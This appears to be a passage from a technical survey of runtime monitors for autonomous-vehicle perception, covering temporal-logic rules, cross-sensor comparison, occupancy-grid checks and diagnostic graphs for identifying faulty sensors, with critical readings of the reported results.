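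The researchers connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA, with YOLO as the detector and a separate tracker. They staged scenes in which a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian steps out. PerceMon checked two rules:

- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the image borders, the previous frame must contain it with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap with its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

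The first rule checks earlier detections of an object that is present now. If the detector loses a pedestrian, the rule is violated only when the detector finds her again, so it has the same delay as the flicker assertion.

The printed formula for the second rule has a logical error. It requires the previous frame to contain at least one object whose box overlaps the current object's box *if* the two are the same object. Any different object meets this condition because the "if" part is false for it. So with two cars in the previous frame, the rule passes even if one of them jumps across the image. Requiring the condition for every object in the previous frame would give the intended rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues report how long the checks took but not how many violations they found, so their results couldn't have revealed the error.

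The computation needed to check a rule depends mainly on how many objects it involves at once. The STPL occlusion rule involves up to three, and the monitor has to try every combination, so doubling the number of detected objects can multiply the computation by eight.

| Objects per frame | STPL occlusion rule, 25 recorded frames | PerceMon's first rule, each new frame |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not measured | 0.007 ms |
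| 5 | 60 ms | 0.014 ms |
| 10 | 441 ms | 0.54 ms |
| 20 | 2.4 s | Not measured |
| 40 | 20 s | Not measured |

The columns show how each tool's running time grows, but they can't be used to compare the tools' speeds, because the STPL counts are maximums, the PerceMon counts are averages, and the rules differ. At ten frames per second, 25 frames cover 2.5 seconds of driving, and the occlusion check with 40 objects took eight times that long on a laptop. Running time also grows faster than the length of the recording. With similar numbers of objects, the same rule took 2.2 seconds for 25 frames of another dataset and 47 seconds for 200 frames. But an STPL rule that mentions one object at a time and only requires it to stay within a fixed area took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames.

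PerceMon needed less than a millisecond per frame with ten objects, a small part of the 100 milliseconds between frames. But its first rule took almost 40 times as long to check with ten objects as with five, and the tests didn't go beyond ten. A busy junction can contain several times as many objects.

### Rules taken from data

Engineers can derive some limits from labelled training data instead of writing them by hand. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks whether an object's label changes over time and whether its box has a usual size for its position in the image, based on the training data. A box as tall as a nearby adult is suspicious if it sits where the training images show only distant people.

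Limits learned from training data save work and suit the camera that recorded the data, but they can be wrong for situations the recordings rarely show. If few training images show a road that climbs steeply ahead, a correct detection of a person on the hill may look abnormal. A handwritten limit on walking speed doesn't have this problem, but it can't account for how the road looks from a particular camera.

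### FAME

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which turns written safety rules into monitors. An engineer writes a rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for measured quantities that change over time, such as distance and confidence. Software then generates the monitor's code, and the developers compare the monitor's output with an offline evaluation of the same rule. In the vehicle, an alarm can trigger a prepared response, such as slowing down or switching to a simpler backup system.

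Yang and Wang tested one rule in CARLA with the detector YOLOv4. While an object classified as a pedestrian was within a 30-metre cone ahead of the vehicle, its confidence score had to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or pedestrians partly hidden by street furniture. The monitor that checked the rule used less than 0.1% of the computing time that YOLOv4 needed.

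In the difficult scenarios, the detector failed the requirement in 31 runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of them (93.5%). In one flagged run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.

The second case depends on how many frames the monitor counts over, which the paper doesn't state. Three bad frames break a 90% rule only if the window contains fewer than 30 frames. At ten frames per second, the monitor would raise an alarm with a two-second window but not with a four-second one.

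The monitor missed two runs in which the detector classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these errors. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a true pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true class of each object is available, but not on the road. A vehicle could instead check whether a label changes from pedestrian to statue, but this would not help if the label was wrong from the start.

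The 93.5% detection rate covers only failures of this requirement. It excludes misplaced boxes, false detections and pedestrians more than 30 metres away, so it isn't the monitor's recall for perception errors in general.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. From this, Yang and Wang calculate with 95% confidence that at most 3.6% of such runs would have a false alarm. If each run lasted a minute, that upper limit would allow about two false alarms per hour of driving. Yang and Wang give no false alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement. Bad weather would make false alarms more likely in those runs.

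### Choosing the numbers

A generated monitor has an advantage over handwritten code because engineers can check the rule separately from the program that implements it. They can also run the same rule on recordings, in a simulator and in the vehicle. But the monitor applies the rule as written, even if it contains a mistake, such as a condition that exempts most objects or a "there exists" that should have been "for all". Engineers therefore need to test each formula on short sequences whose correct results they already know.

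Whoever writes the rules also has to choose the frame counts and thresholds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if a ban on class changes is too strict, a rule could require the right class in four out of five frames or at some other rate, but they don't derive the rate. One of the motivating questions in the project description *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* is how many frames a misclassification may last. In FAME, developers adjust thresholds and time windows in tests to reduce false alarms while still catching failures. The tests show which settings separate good runs from bad ones, but not how long the vehicle can safely wait, which depends on its speed and braking distance.

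Writing a rule in temporal logic doesn't ensure that its time limit is sensible. A rule that lets a pedestrian go undetected for 30 frames is as valid a formula as one that allows two, but at ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in 30 frames.

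## Comparing sensors that see the same space

Comparing two sensors can catch an error that repeats in every frame, as early as the first frame. For example, if a detector never reports a stationary lorry, comparing its output with earlier frames won't reveal the error, but a second sensor may still detect the lorry.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness in each direction. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it, for instance from how large a car appears. A lidar measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, but the points it records have no colour and are further apart on distant objects. A radar measures distance with radio waves and uses the change in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Radar works better in rain and fog than the other two but gives only a coarse outline of an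 object.

Before comparing two sensors' outputs, a monitor has to align the measurements in time, convert them to the same coordinates, and discard whatever lies outside the space that both sensors cover. It can then match the objects the sensors report and flag any that only one of them reports.

### Aligning the measurements in time

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, give typical rates of 30 to 60 frames per second for cameras and 10 to 20 for lidars. Common software pairs each camera frame with the lidar sweep whose timestamp is closest, and rejects the pair if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. At ten sweeps per second, the closest sweep can be 50 milliseconds away. If a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance between them shrinks in that time by

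20 m/s × 0.05 s = 1 m.

A known time gap between readings does little harm, because software can shift the lorry by the distance it covered during the gap. An error of 50 milliseconds in a timestamp is worse, because the software does not correct for it. The pairing rule compares only timestamps, so it accepts an old sweep with a recent timestamp.

Even a correct timestamp only approximates when each part of a lidar sweep was measured. If a lidar spins ten times per second, its measurements of a car ahead and a car behind are 50 milliseconds apart. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset for vehicles that share sensor data, tests a correction that gives each object the average time of its own lidar points and pairs it with the nearest camera frame. With ordinary timestamps, the lidar and camera data overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 39% of objects. The correction raised this to 59%, so a monitor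 that required this much overlap would still have rejected about four in ten correct pairs.

Engineers can also make the sensors measure at the same time. Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, used a microcontroller that sends all sensors a common trigger signal. But a shared trigger doesn't guarantee that the measurements align in time. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) reports that, in a roadside installation, the lidar and camera data fitted best with delays of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds for the three cameras. An object moving at 20 metres per second covers 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3 metres during those delays.

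### Converting to common coordinates

Each sensor measures positions relative to itself. To convert a point p into vehicle coordinates, software computes

p′ = R·p + t,

where the rotation R describes which way the sensor points and t is its position on the vehicle. Engineers determine both by calibration, and a knock to the sensor can change them later. If R is wrong by half a degree to the side, an object 50 metres away moves sideways by

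50 m × tan 0.5° = 0.44 m.

The error is only 9 centimetres at 10 metres. But at 50 metres, the two sensors' boxes for the same pedestrian, who is about half a metre wide, would barely overlap, with an IoU of about 0.07.

Research on vehicles that combine their sensor data gives some idea of how misalignment affects detection. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), every model tested in simulated fog and heavy rain became less accurate as errors in angle and position grew to 0.6 degrees and 0.6 metres. *Sparse2comm* (2026) notes that delays and position errors both appear as displacement, and corrects time before position. The two are easier to tell apart because displacement from a timing error grows with relative speed, while displacement from an angular error grows with distance. If the car ahead keeps the same speed as the monitoring vehicle, a timing error hardly changes its measured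 position, so any constant sideways offset probably comes from calibration.

### Finding the shared space and matching objects

The camera's detector can't detect a pedestrian outside the camera's view, so the monitor has to ignore such cases. The shared space also changes with conditions. Stelzer and colleagues gave each range sensor a confidence range that shrinks in conditions such as bright sunlight, and excluded measurements beyond it. A monitor that does the same avoids false alarms from a sensor impaired by bright light, but it stops checking the excluded space.

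Matching needs a tolerance for the remaining errors. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes benchmark matches detections to labels by the distance between their centres, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Overlap would be a poor measure because sparse lidar points often don't show an object's full extent. A monitor could use the same limits to match detections between sensors. With a limit of 0.5 metres, the 1-metre timing error would cause a false alarm. Raising the limit to 4 metres would prevent this, but the monitor might then match a pedestrian that only the camera detected with a different pedestrian, three metres away, that only the lidar detected, and so overlook both missed detections.

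The benchmark also leaves out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so its scores can't measure how often a camera detects objects that the other sensors miss.

### Comparing two object lists

The most direct spatial check runs a separate network on each sensor and compares their object lists. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built such a monitor as part of what they call a "dependability cage" (*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, 2024). It compares a list from a camera with one from a lidar. Both lists give each object's class, width and height, distance, time of measurement and confidence score.

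The monitor uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle and dimensions to compute a region around it, and ignores objects outside that region. It then looks for pairs of objects, one from each network's list, whose class, distance and size agree within set thresholds. If any object has no match, the lists are inconsistent. Two empty lists count as consistent, so the check passes if both networks miss the same pedestrian.

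The sensors run at different rates, so the monitor keeps each object until a timeout. In the published algorithm, an unmatched object makes the result "inconsistent" only once it is older than the timeout. A longer timeout gives a slow sensor more time to confirm an object, but it also delays detection.

The paper mentions two sources for the thresholds, empirical tests and a hazard analysis, which could give quite different values. Tests show how much two correct detections usually differ, while a hazard analysis shows how large a difference is dangerous. If correct detections of a cyclist often differ by a metre and an error of half a metre is dangerous, no threshold can catch the dangerous errors without also often flagging correct detections.

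Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. A wooden dummy stood outside the monitored region in one scene and inside it in another, and both times only the lidar's network detected it. In the remaining scene, both networks detected a traffic light inside the region. The monitor gave the right result each time, but three still scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The two lists were also not fully independent, because both networks used the same type of detector and the software took distances from the lidar unit's measurements. Comparing distances therefore could not have revealed an error in those measurements.

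The group has since moved the monitor to a full-size Volkswagen ID.3. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor in a car park by placing a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera's network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar's network assigned no vehicle class to the few points it received from the box. When the poster entered the monitored region, this mismatch triggered an emergency stop.

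Stopping was reasonable, since the box was in the way. Both sensors had detected something there, but the networks classified it differently. The design requires a majority of independent networks to confirm each object, and this vehicle had only two, so there was no majority when they differed.

This evaluation was also qualitative and reported no detection or false alarm rates. Estimating these rates would require recordings with many objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) collects this kind of data. It records whether two detectors disagree about each object and relates the disagreement to the object's attributes.

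### Looking for missed objects in occupied space

A monitor can check a list of detected objects against an *occupancy grid* instead of a second object list. The grid is a map that divides the ground into cells and marks which ones contain an obstacle. An occupied cell with no reported object suggests a missed detection, and a reported object with no occupied cells suggests a false detection.

A lidar also receives returns from the road, bridges and overhanging branches. If the monitor treats them all as obstacles, it will raise alarms constantly. To prevent this, *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, Intel Labs, 2022) describes a hierarchical monitor that filters the lidar points before it builds the grid.

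The first filter uses geometry. It follows the points upwards from the lowest laser beam and calculates the slope between neighbours. A slope above 5 degrees suggests that the road has ended and an obstacle has begun. The filter then gives each point an obstacle score P_O. Road points and points high enough to drive under score 0, points clearly between those heights score 1, and ambiguous points score between 0 and 1.

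Two neural networks help with the ambiguous points. One uses the lidar data to estimate whether an object occupies the point's location (P_N). The other assigns classes to the pixels of the camera image, which gives a score for whether the point falls on a relevant object (P_S). The monitor keeps a point if any of these conditions holds:

- P_O > 0.9
- P_O > 0.5, P_S > 0.7 and P_N > 0.2
- P_O > 0.5 and P_N > 0.6
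- P_O > 0.5 and P_S > 0.9

The networks can't remove a point that the geometric filter classifies as a clear obstacle, so Buerkle and colleagues can use them without making detection of prominent objects depend on them. But the networks also can't restore a point with a score of 0.5 or less, so detecting very low obstacles still depends on the geometric filter.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from the Lyft dataset, covering only the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. This zone contained 3,046 labelled objects. For the detector, they used PointPillars, a network that uses lidar data, and varied its confidence threshold. The monitor then corrected the detector's list of objects.

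| Confidence threshold | Missed by PointPillars | False detections by PointPillars | Missed after correction | False detections after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor reduced the misses from 90 to 4 but added 53 false detections. At 0.1, it reduced both misses and false detections, because it also removed some reported objects where the grid was empty. The four objects still missed were each heavily hidden behind a closer vehicle that the monitor had found.

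Monitor recall depends on the detector as well as the monitor. Assuming the four remaining objects were also among the detector's misses, recall was 78% at a threshold of 0.1, 96% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.8. A better-tuned detector makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are hard to find.

Without the two networks, the geometric filter missed 15 objects and produced 41 false detections. Adding the networks cut the misses to 4 but raised the false detections to 59. The paper's false alarm rate of under 2% is the share of reported objects that were false, so it doesn't measure how often a vehicle would brake unnecessarily. The false detections came from roadside plants, low branches and spray behind a car on a wet road. Such detections can persist for many frames, or throughout a rainy journey.

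The definition of a detection was also generous, since an object counted as found if its labelled box touched just one occupied cell. A detection by this standard can reveal that a lorry is missing from the list, but not where the lorry ends.

### An obstacle check with a calculable range

Buerkle and colleagues measured how often their monitor missed objects, whereas Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, wanted to derive in advance when an obstacle detector is guaranteed to succeed. Their architecture, called Synergistic Redundancy in an earlier version of the paper, has two layers. The mission layer drives the car with ordinary neural networks from Baidu's Apollo software. The safety layer runs Depth Clustering, an algorithm without a neural network that separates lidar points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the obstacle points.

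For the lidar in their simulator, they derived the condition

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034,

where y is the obstacle's height and x its distance, both in metres. An obstacle that meets this condition is certain to be detected, provided it is wide enough, not too close to the car, and the laser beams return properly from the first thing they hit. For the back of a saloon car, which Bansal and colleagues take to be 0.75 metres high, this gives a range of 21.2 metres.

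The range determines a speed limit. With a delay L, a deceleration a and a distance D in which to stop, the highest safe speed is

v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD).

Bansal and colleagues used a delay of 0.01 seconds, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.1 metres, so D is 21.1 metres and v is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. Their safety layer took nearly 0.05 seconds to compute in the worst case measured, but using that time as the delay lowers the limit only to about 63 km/h. The obstacle's height has a much larger effect. If the vehicle must also stop for a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed range falls to 9 metres and the limit to about 41 km/h.

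During a drive, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with Apollo's object list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and could collide with the vehicle before it can stop, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. If a missing obstacle poses no such risk, the safety layer only reports it. It also releases the brake as soon as Apollo detects the obstacle, even if Apollo then fails to avoid it. Bansal and colleagues chose to release the brake because the safety layer can't plan a route, and hitting a deer that jumps onto the road, for example, may be safer than swerving into another car.

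The check ignores object classes. Bansal and colleagues argue that a vehicle can avoid collisions if it knows which parts of the road are occupied, even if it doesn't know what occupies them. But a check for missing obstacles would probably not have triggered braking in the Tempe crash, where the system mispredicted the woman's path.

On recordings from Waymo's vehicles, the algorithm missed none of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, though some cases looked like misses at first. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the group's earlier analysis of the algorithm, attributes 153 of these apparent misses to labelled boxes larger than the obstacle.

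The researchers tested the braking response in 2,400 simulated runs. A car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away at 5 to 40 metres per second, and in some runs the mission layer was artificially made to miss the vehicle. Compared with braking fully from the start, the safety layer produced the same outcomes up to the calculated speed limit but allowed more collisions above it. These runs show that the response works after a miss, but they don't measure how often Apollo misses vehicles. The tests don't measure the rate of false alarms either, but in one slow run past a vehicle in the next lane, mistaken detections caused some extra braking with little effect on speed.

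Fog and rain can absorb the laser light, so the guarantee depends on the weather. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues reduce the speed limit of 64 km/h to about a third in haze (roughly 20 km/h) and a tenth in dense fog (roughly 6 km/h).

### What a simpler measurement can and can't confirm

A neural network may miss an overturned trailer because its training images contained nothing similar. A geometric filter doesn't have this weakness, because it needs only enough lidar points at the right height to detect an obstacle. Two networks trained on similar scenes might both miss the trailer, even if they use different sensors.

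However, an occupancy check can't confirm an object's class. In the Volkswagen test, it would have confirmed that something stood in the road, but it wouldn't have flagged the box being labeled a truck. It also couldn't distinguish a pedestrian from a post of the same size, although the planner must account for the fact that a pedestrian might step forward. Comparing object lists can reveal such class errors, but it also raises alarms when the networks disagree about a harmless label.

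An independent algorithm doesn't help if the sensor supplies false data. PointPillars and Intel's geometric filter both used lidar points, and Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other sensors in a real vehicle. *MirrorGuard* (2026) gives an example in which mirror reflections create lidar points where there is no object. In real recordings, these points filled an average of 9.8 occupancy grid cells per sweep. At a confidence threshold of 0.35, two neural networks falsely detected a car there in 13 and 4 of 216 sweeps. In those sweeps, checking either network against the grid could have confirmed a car that did not exist.

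The racing car described in *HALO* (2025) detects opponents by clustering lidar points, by running a neural network on the same points, and by radar. Comparing the first two can expose errors in the network, and comparing either with the radar can expose errors in the lidar.

### Why the check should come before fusion

Most vehicles combine, or *fuse*, their sensors' data into one estimate. This usually improves accuracy, but it can erase the disagreement that a monitor needs. Suppose the camera's software places a car at z₁ = 30 metres with a standard deviation σ₁ of 2 metres, and the lidar places it at z₂ = 36 metres with a standard deviation σ₂ of 0.2 metres. The standard method weights each measurement by its precision:

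z = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), with variance 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The fused distance is 35.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The two measurements differ by about three times the standard deviation expected for their difference, which a monitor should flag. But the variance formula doesn't contain z₁ or z₂, so the fused standard deviation would also be 0.2 metres if both sensors had reported 36 metres.

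Neural networks that fuse the data internally can hide disagreement in a similar way. Shahriar and colleagues found that fused detectors relied heavily on lidar. Delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced mean average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. In one example with a five-frame delay, the predicted boxes shifted towards where the objects had been, even though the camera image was current.

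Later checks could easily miss this error. If a car moves steadily and the delay stays constant, its late boxes also move steadily, so they fit the tracker's predictions. Comparing the fused boxes with an occupancy grid from the same late lidar data wouldn't help either, because both would be wrong by the same distance. Comparing the camera's detections with the lidar's before fusion could reveal the shift.

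For this reason, the 2026 version of the dependability cage compares the separate object lists before fusing them and excludes inconsistent ones. If a vehicle's only network fuses the sensors internally, there are no separate lists to compare, so its developers would have to add a detector for each sensor and find the computing power to run them. A geometric check needs less computing power. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the safety layer's obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the mission layer's segmentation step.

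## Working out which sensor or module is wrong

When two sensors disagree, the monitor needs more evidence to work out which one is wrong, usually from a third sensor.

Suppose the monitor compares a camera, a radar and a lidar in pairs. If at most one of them is wrong, each possible fault produces its own pattern:

| Faulty sensor | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
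| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Radar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The table identifies the wrong sensor if two sensors make the same error. If the radar and the lidar both miss a pedestrian whom the camera detects, they agree with each other and the camera disagrees with both. A faulty camera produces the same pattern, so a monitor that used the table would reject the camera even though it was right.

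The risk of picking the wrong sensor depends on how often sensors fail together. Suppose the camera is wrong in 5% of frames and the radar and lidar in 2% each. If their errors are independent, the radar and lidar are both wrong in only 0.04% of frames, so when the camera disagrees with both, the camera is more than 100 times as likely to be wrong as they are. But if the radar and lidar miss the same objects in 1% of frames, a monitor that picks the camera in these disagreements would be wrong about one time in six.

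Tolerances can also produce a pattern of disagreement that matches no row of the table. Suppose two positions count as agreeing if they are less than 2.5 metres apart, and the camera places a car at 30 metres, the lidar at 32 and the radar at 34. Only the camera and radar disagree, and either could be wrong.

### Diagnostic graphs

The software that fuses data from a perception system's three sensors can also make mistakes, so its output needs checking too. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, organise the checks in a *diagnostic graph*, a tool that computer engineers developed in the 1960s to find faulty processors. Each node is a module with its output, such as the camera's detector and its object list. Each edge is a consistency test that one module runs on another's output. The pattern of passed and failed tests helps identify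 which modules are faulty.

The method assumes that a correct module always gives the right test result, while a faulty module may give any result. Antonante and colleagues illustrate this with five units in a ring, each testing the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports a fault in it. A faulty unit 5 could give the same report about a working unit 1, but unit 4 tests unit 5 and reports no fault. If there is only one fault, it must therefore be in unit 1.

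The ring can't always identify two faults. Suppose unit 5 reports a fault in unit 1, unit 2 reports a fault in unit 3, and the other tests pass. The faulty units may be 1 and 3, or they may be 1 and 2, in which case unit 2's report about unit 3 is false.

A graph's *diagnosability* is the largest number of simultaneous faults that can always be identified uniquely from its test results. Identifying κ faults requires at least 2κ + 1 modules, so two sensors are too few to identify even one fault, three allow at most one to be identified, and identifying two takes at least five. Each module must also be tested by at least κ others, and every sufficiently large group of modules must test enough modules outside the group. The ring has five units, but each is tested by only one other, so its diagnosability is 1.

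### What earlier frames add

Earlier frames can supply some of the missing evidence. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in the later conference version of the same paper, treat a module's output in each frame as a separate node and add tests between frames, such as whether an object has disappeared. Their graph for object detection has four nodes per frame, one each for the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software. Its diagnosability is 1 for a single frame and 2 for two consecutive frames.

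A camera that is wrong in both frames counts as two faults. The larger graph can identify one sensor that is wrong in both frames, or two sensors that are wrong in the same frame but right in the other. Two sensors that are wrong in both frames count as four faults, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A fused estimate adds a node to the graph but isn't an independent source, so one faulty sensor can corrupt it and leave the monitor with two faults to identify. In a vehicle localization experiment, Antonante and colleagues fed false GPS positions to Baidu's Apollo software in the driving simulator LGSVL, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. Their graph compared the GPS, the motion sensors and the fused position. The monitor detected a fault in every run, but it never identified the faulty modules with a single-frame graph, and it identified them 46% of the time with two frames. The false GPS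 data had also corrupted the fused position, so there were two faults in a graph that could identify only one. The researchers suggest that the fusion software should reject outlying measurements, which would leave the GPS as the only fault.

The 2021 paper also tested whether the monitor could detect faults in time to prevent a crash. The researchers simulated a 2020 accident in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned lorry, and Apollo hit the lorry in 14 of 20 runs. On average, faults appeared about four seconds before impact, and Antonante and colleagues conclude that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the collisions. The monitor rated an inconsistency as severe if it concerned the vehicle's own lane, and their table lists 91.5% of severe alarms as correct in rain and 100% in clear weather at noon. The correct and false percentages add up to 100 in every condition, so they measure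 how many alarms were justified, not how many collisions the monitor would have prevented. Some false alarms in rain arose because Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles.

### Searching for the most likely fault

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses a more detailed graph, whose nodes are individual failures and the tests that cover them. The paper applies it to Apollo's three detectors and its fusion software. Each of these four modules can fail, and its object list can have a missed or false detection, a wrong position or a wrong class, which makes 16 possible failures.

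Eighteen tests compare every pair of lists in three ways. A test fails if the lists contain different numbers of objects in the space that both cover, if matched objects are at least 2.5 metres apart, or if their classes differ. The researchers compared three methods of identifying failures from the results:

- The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. In the three-sensor case, a faulty camera explains both disagreements, while the alternative needs two faulty sensors, so the method picks the camera.
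- The probabilistic method uses a *factor graph*, a model that combines the probabilities of related events. It learns from training data how reliable each test is and how often each module fails, and then looks for the most probable combination of failures.
- The learned method trains a graph neural network, a network that works on nodes and their connections, to predict the failures directly from the test results.

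The probabilistic method needs a model of an unreliable test. Suppose a test covers n possible failures, of which k are present. It detects each one with probability d and raises a false alarm for each absent one with probability a. In the researchers' model, the probability that the test passes is then

P(pass) = (1 − d)ᵏ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, a comparison of two detectors passes 90% of the time if both are right, 9.5% if one is wrong and 1% if both are wrong. These rates are reasonable if the detectors' errors are unrelated. But if both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the comparison will almost always pass, although the formula gives a probability of only 1%.

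Antonante and colleagues tested the methods in LGSVL on ten scenarios, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, an overturned lorry and two turkeys on the road. They varied the weather and the time of day, ran the tests every 0.3 seconds and used about 160 sets of results for the final evaluation. They also tried two simple rules. One treats everything covered by a failed test as faulty. The other uses a fixed reliability ranking, with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera, and treats the lower-ranked of the two modules as faulty.

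| Method | Accuracy, one frame | Accuracy, two frames | Time, one frame | Time, two frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 93.6% | 0.79 ms | 2.53 ms |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 89.3% | 3.25 ms | 3.68 ms |
| Neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.59 ms | 0.85 ms |
| Neural network (GIN) | 91.9% | 93.2% | 0.48 ms | 0.50 ms |
| Fixed ranking | 92.4% | 90.2% | 0.10 ms | 0.27 ms |
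| Everything covered by a failed test | 84.8% | 83.9% | 0.10 ms | 0.26 ms |

Of the four network designs, GraphSAGE was best with one frame and GIN was best with two. All the methods in the table are fast enough for a moving vehicle, and they differ little in accuracy. Out of 2,640 decisions with one frame, the factor graph got only 12 more right than GraphSAGE.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the factor graph finds failures, because most of the decisions involve no failure. The published percentages imply that the single-frame evaluation contained 146 object-list failures among 1,980 decisions. A program that never reported a failure would have been 92.6% accurate on these decisions, compared with 96.7% for the factor graph. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 failures (67%) and reported 17 that had not occurred.

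Identifying the faulty module was harder. With one frame, the fixed ranking was right in 85.6% of these decisions and the factor graph in 83.0%. The ranking always puts the camera first as the most likely source of error, which probably worked well because the camera often failed in these scenarios. A vehicle with mostly lidar faults would need a different order.

The simple rules were also better at detecting that something was wrong, without identifying what. With one frame, they were 89.1% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor could use a simple rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to look for the cause.

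The tests can misclassify some errors. If a detector misses one pedestrian and reports another who doesn't exist, the number of objects is still right, and the matching step may pair the real pedestrian with the false one and report a wrong position. The researchers used the same three tests to compare each object list with the simulator's true objects, so the evaluation labels can be wrong in the same way.

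### How much the guarantee depends on the tests

The diagnosability of the 2022 graph depends on how reliable its tests are. It is 5 if every test fails whenever anything it covers is wrong. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, for example because two detectors share an error. It drops to 0 if a test may pass when anything it covers is wrong, because one undetected failure then produces the same test results as no failure. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build, and their deterministic method assumes it.

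Even a diagnosability of 3 can be too low for a single missed pedestrian. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the graph counts two failures, one in the camera's detector and one in its object list. If the fused list misses the pedestrian too, the total rises to four.

The test can fail when the sensors that can see an object make the same error. In another simulation, a deer crossed the road, and at first the radar detected it but the camera did not. The factor graph correctly identified the camera's miss 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists of detected objects agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer was back in the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test should account for the fact that an object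 is unlikely to vanish just because it leaves one sensor's view.

They ran this scenario ten times in different light and weather, with no false alarms and an average warning of 7.54 seconds. All these results are from simulation, and they leave tests on real recordings to future work.

### Identifying a fault with only two sensors

A vehicle that has only a camera and a radar can't settle a disagreement between them by majority vote. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using earlier frames as a third source. Software would predict the current scene from previous fused frames and the vehicle's own motion, then compare each sensor's data with the prediction. If the predicted distance to a car is 40 metres, and the radar gives 39.5 metres but the camera gives 31, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

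The researchers have not tested this idea. They describe it as an optional part of a design for future systems, along with giving a suspect sensor less weight and switching to a single sensor if the other becomes unusable. They did test how corrupted data from one sensor at a time affects five existing camera-radar models, using recordings from the nuScenes dataset. For the object detector CRN, corrupted camera images reduced mean average precision by up to 25%, while corrupted radar data reduced it by at most 8%. The models rely mainly on the camera and discard many radar readings that don't fit the image.

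This dependence on the camera could undermine the proposed prediction. If a camera error begins gradually or lasts for many frames, it enters the fused frames on which the prediction is based. The prediction then shifts towards the error, and the correct radar data appear wrong. New objects cause a similar problem, because when the radar is the first to detect one, its correct data differ from the prediction. The idea is more promising for sudden faults, such as a splash of mud on the lens.

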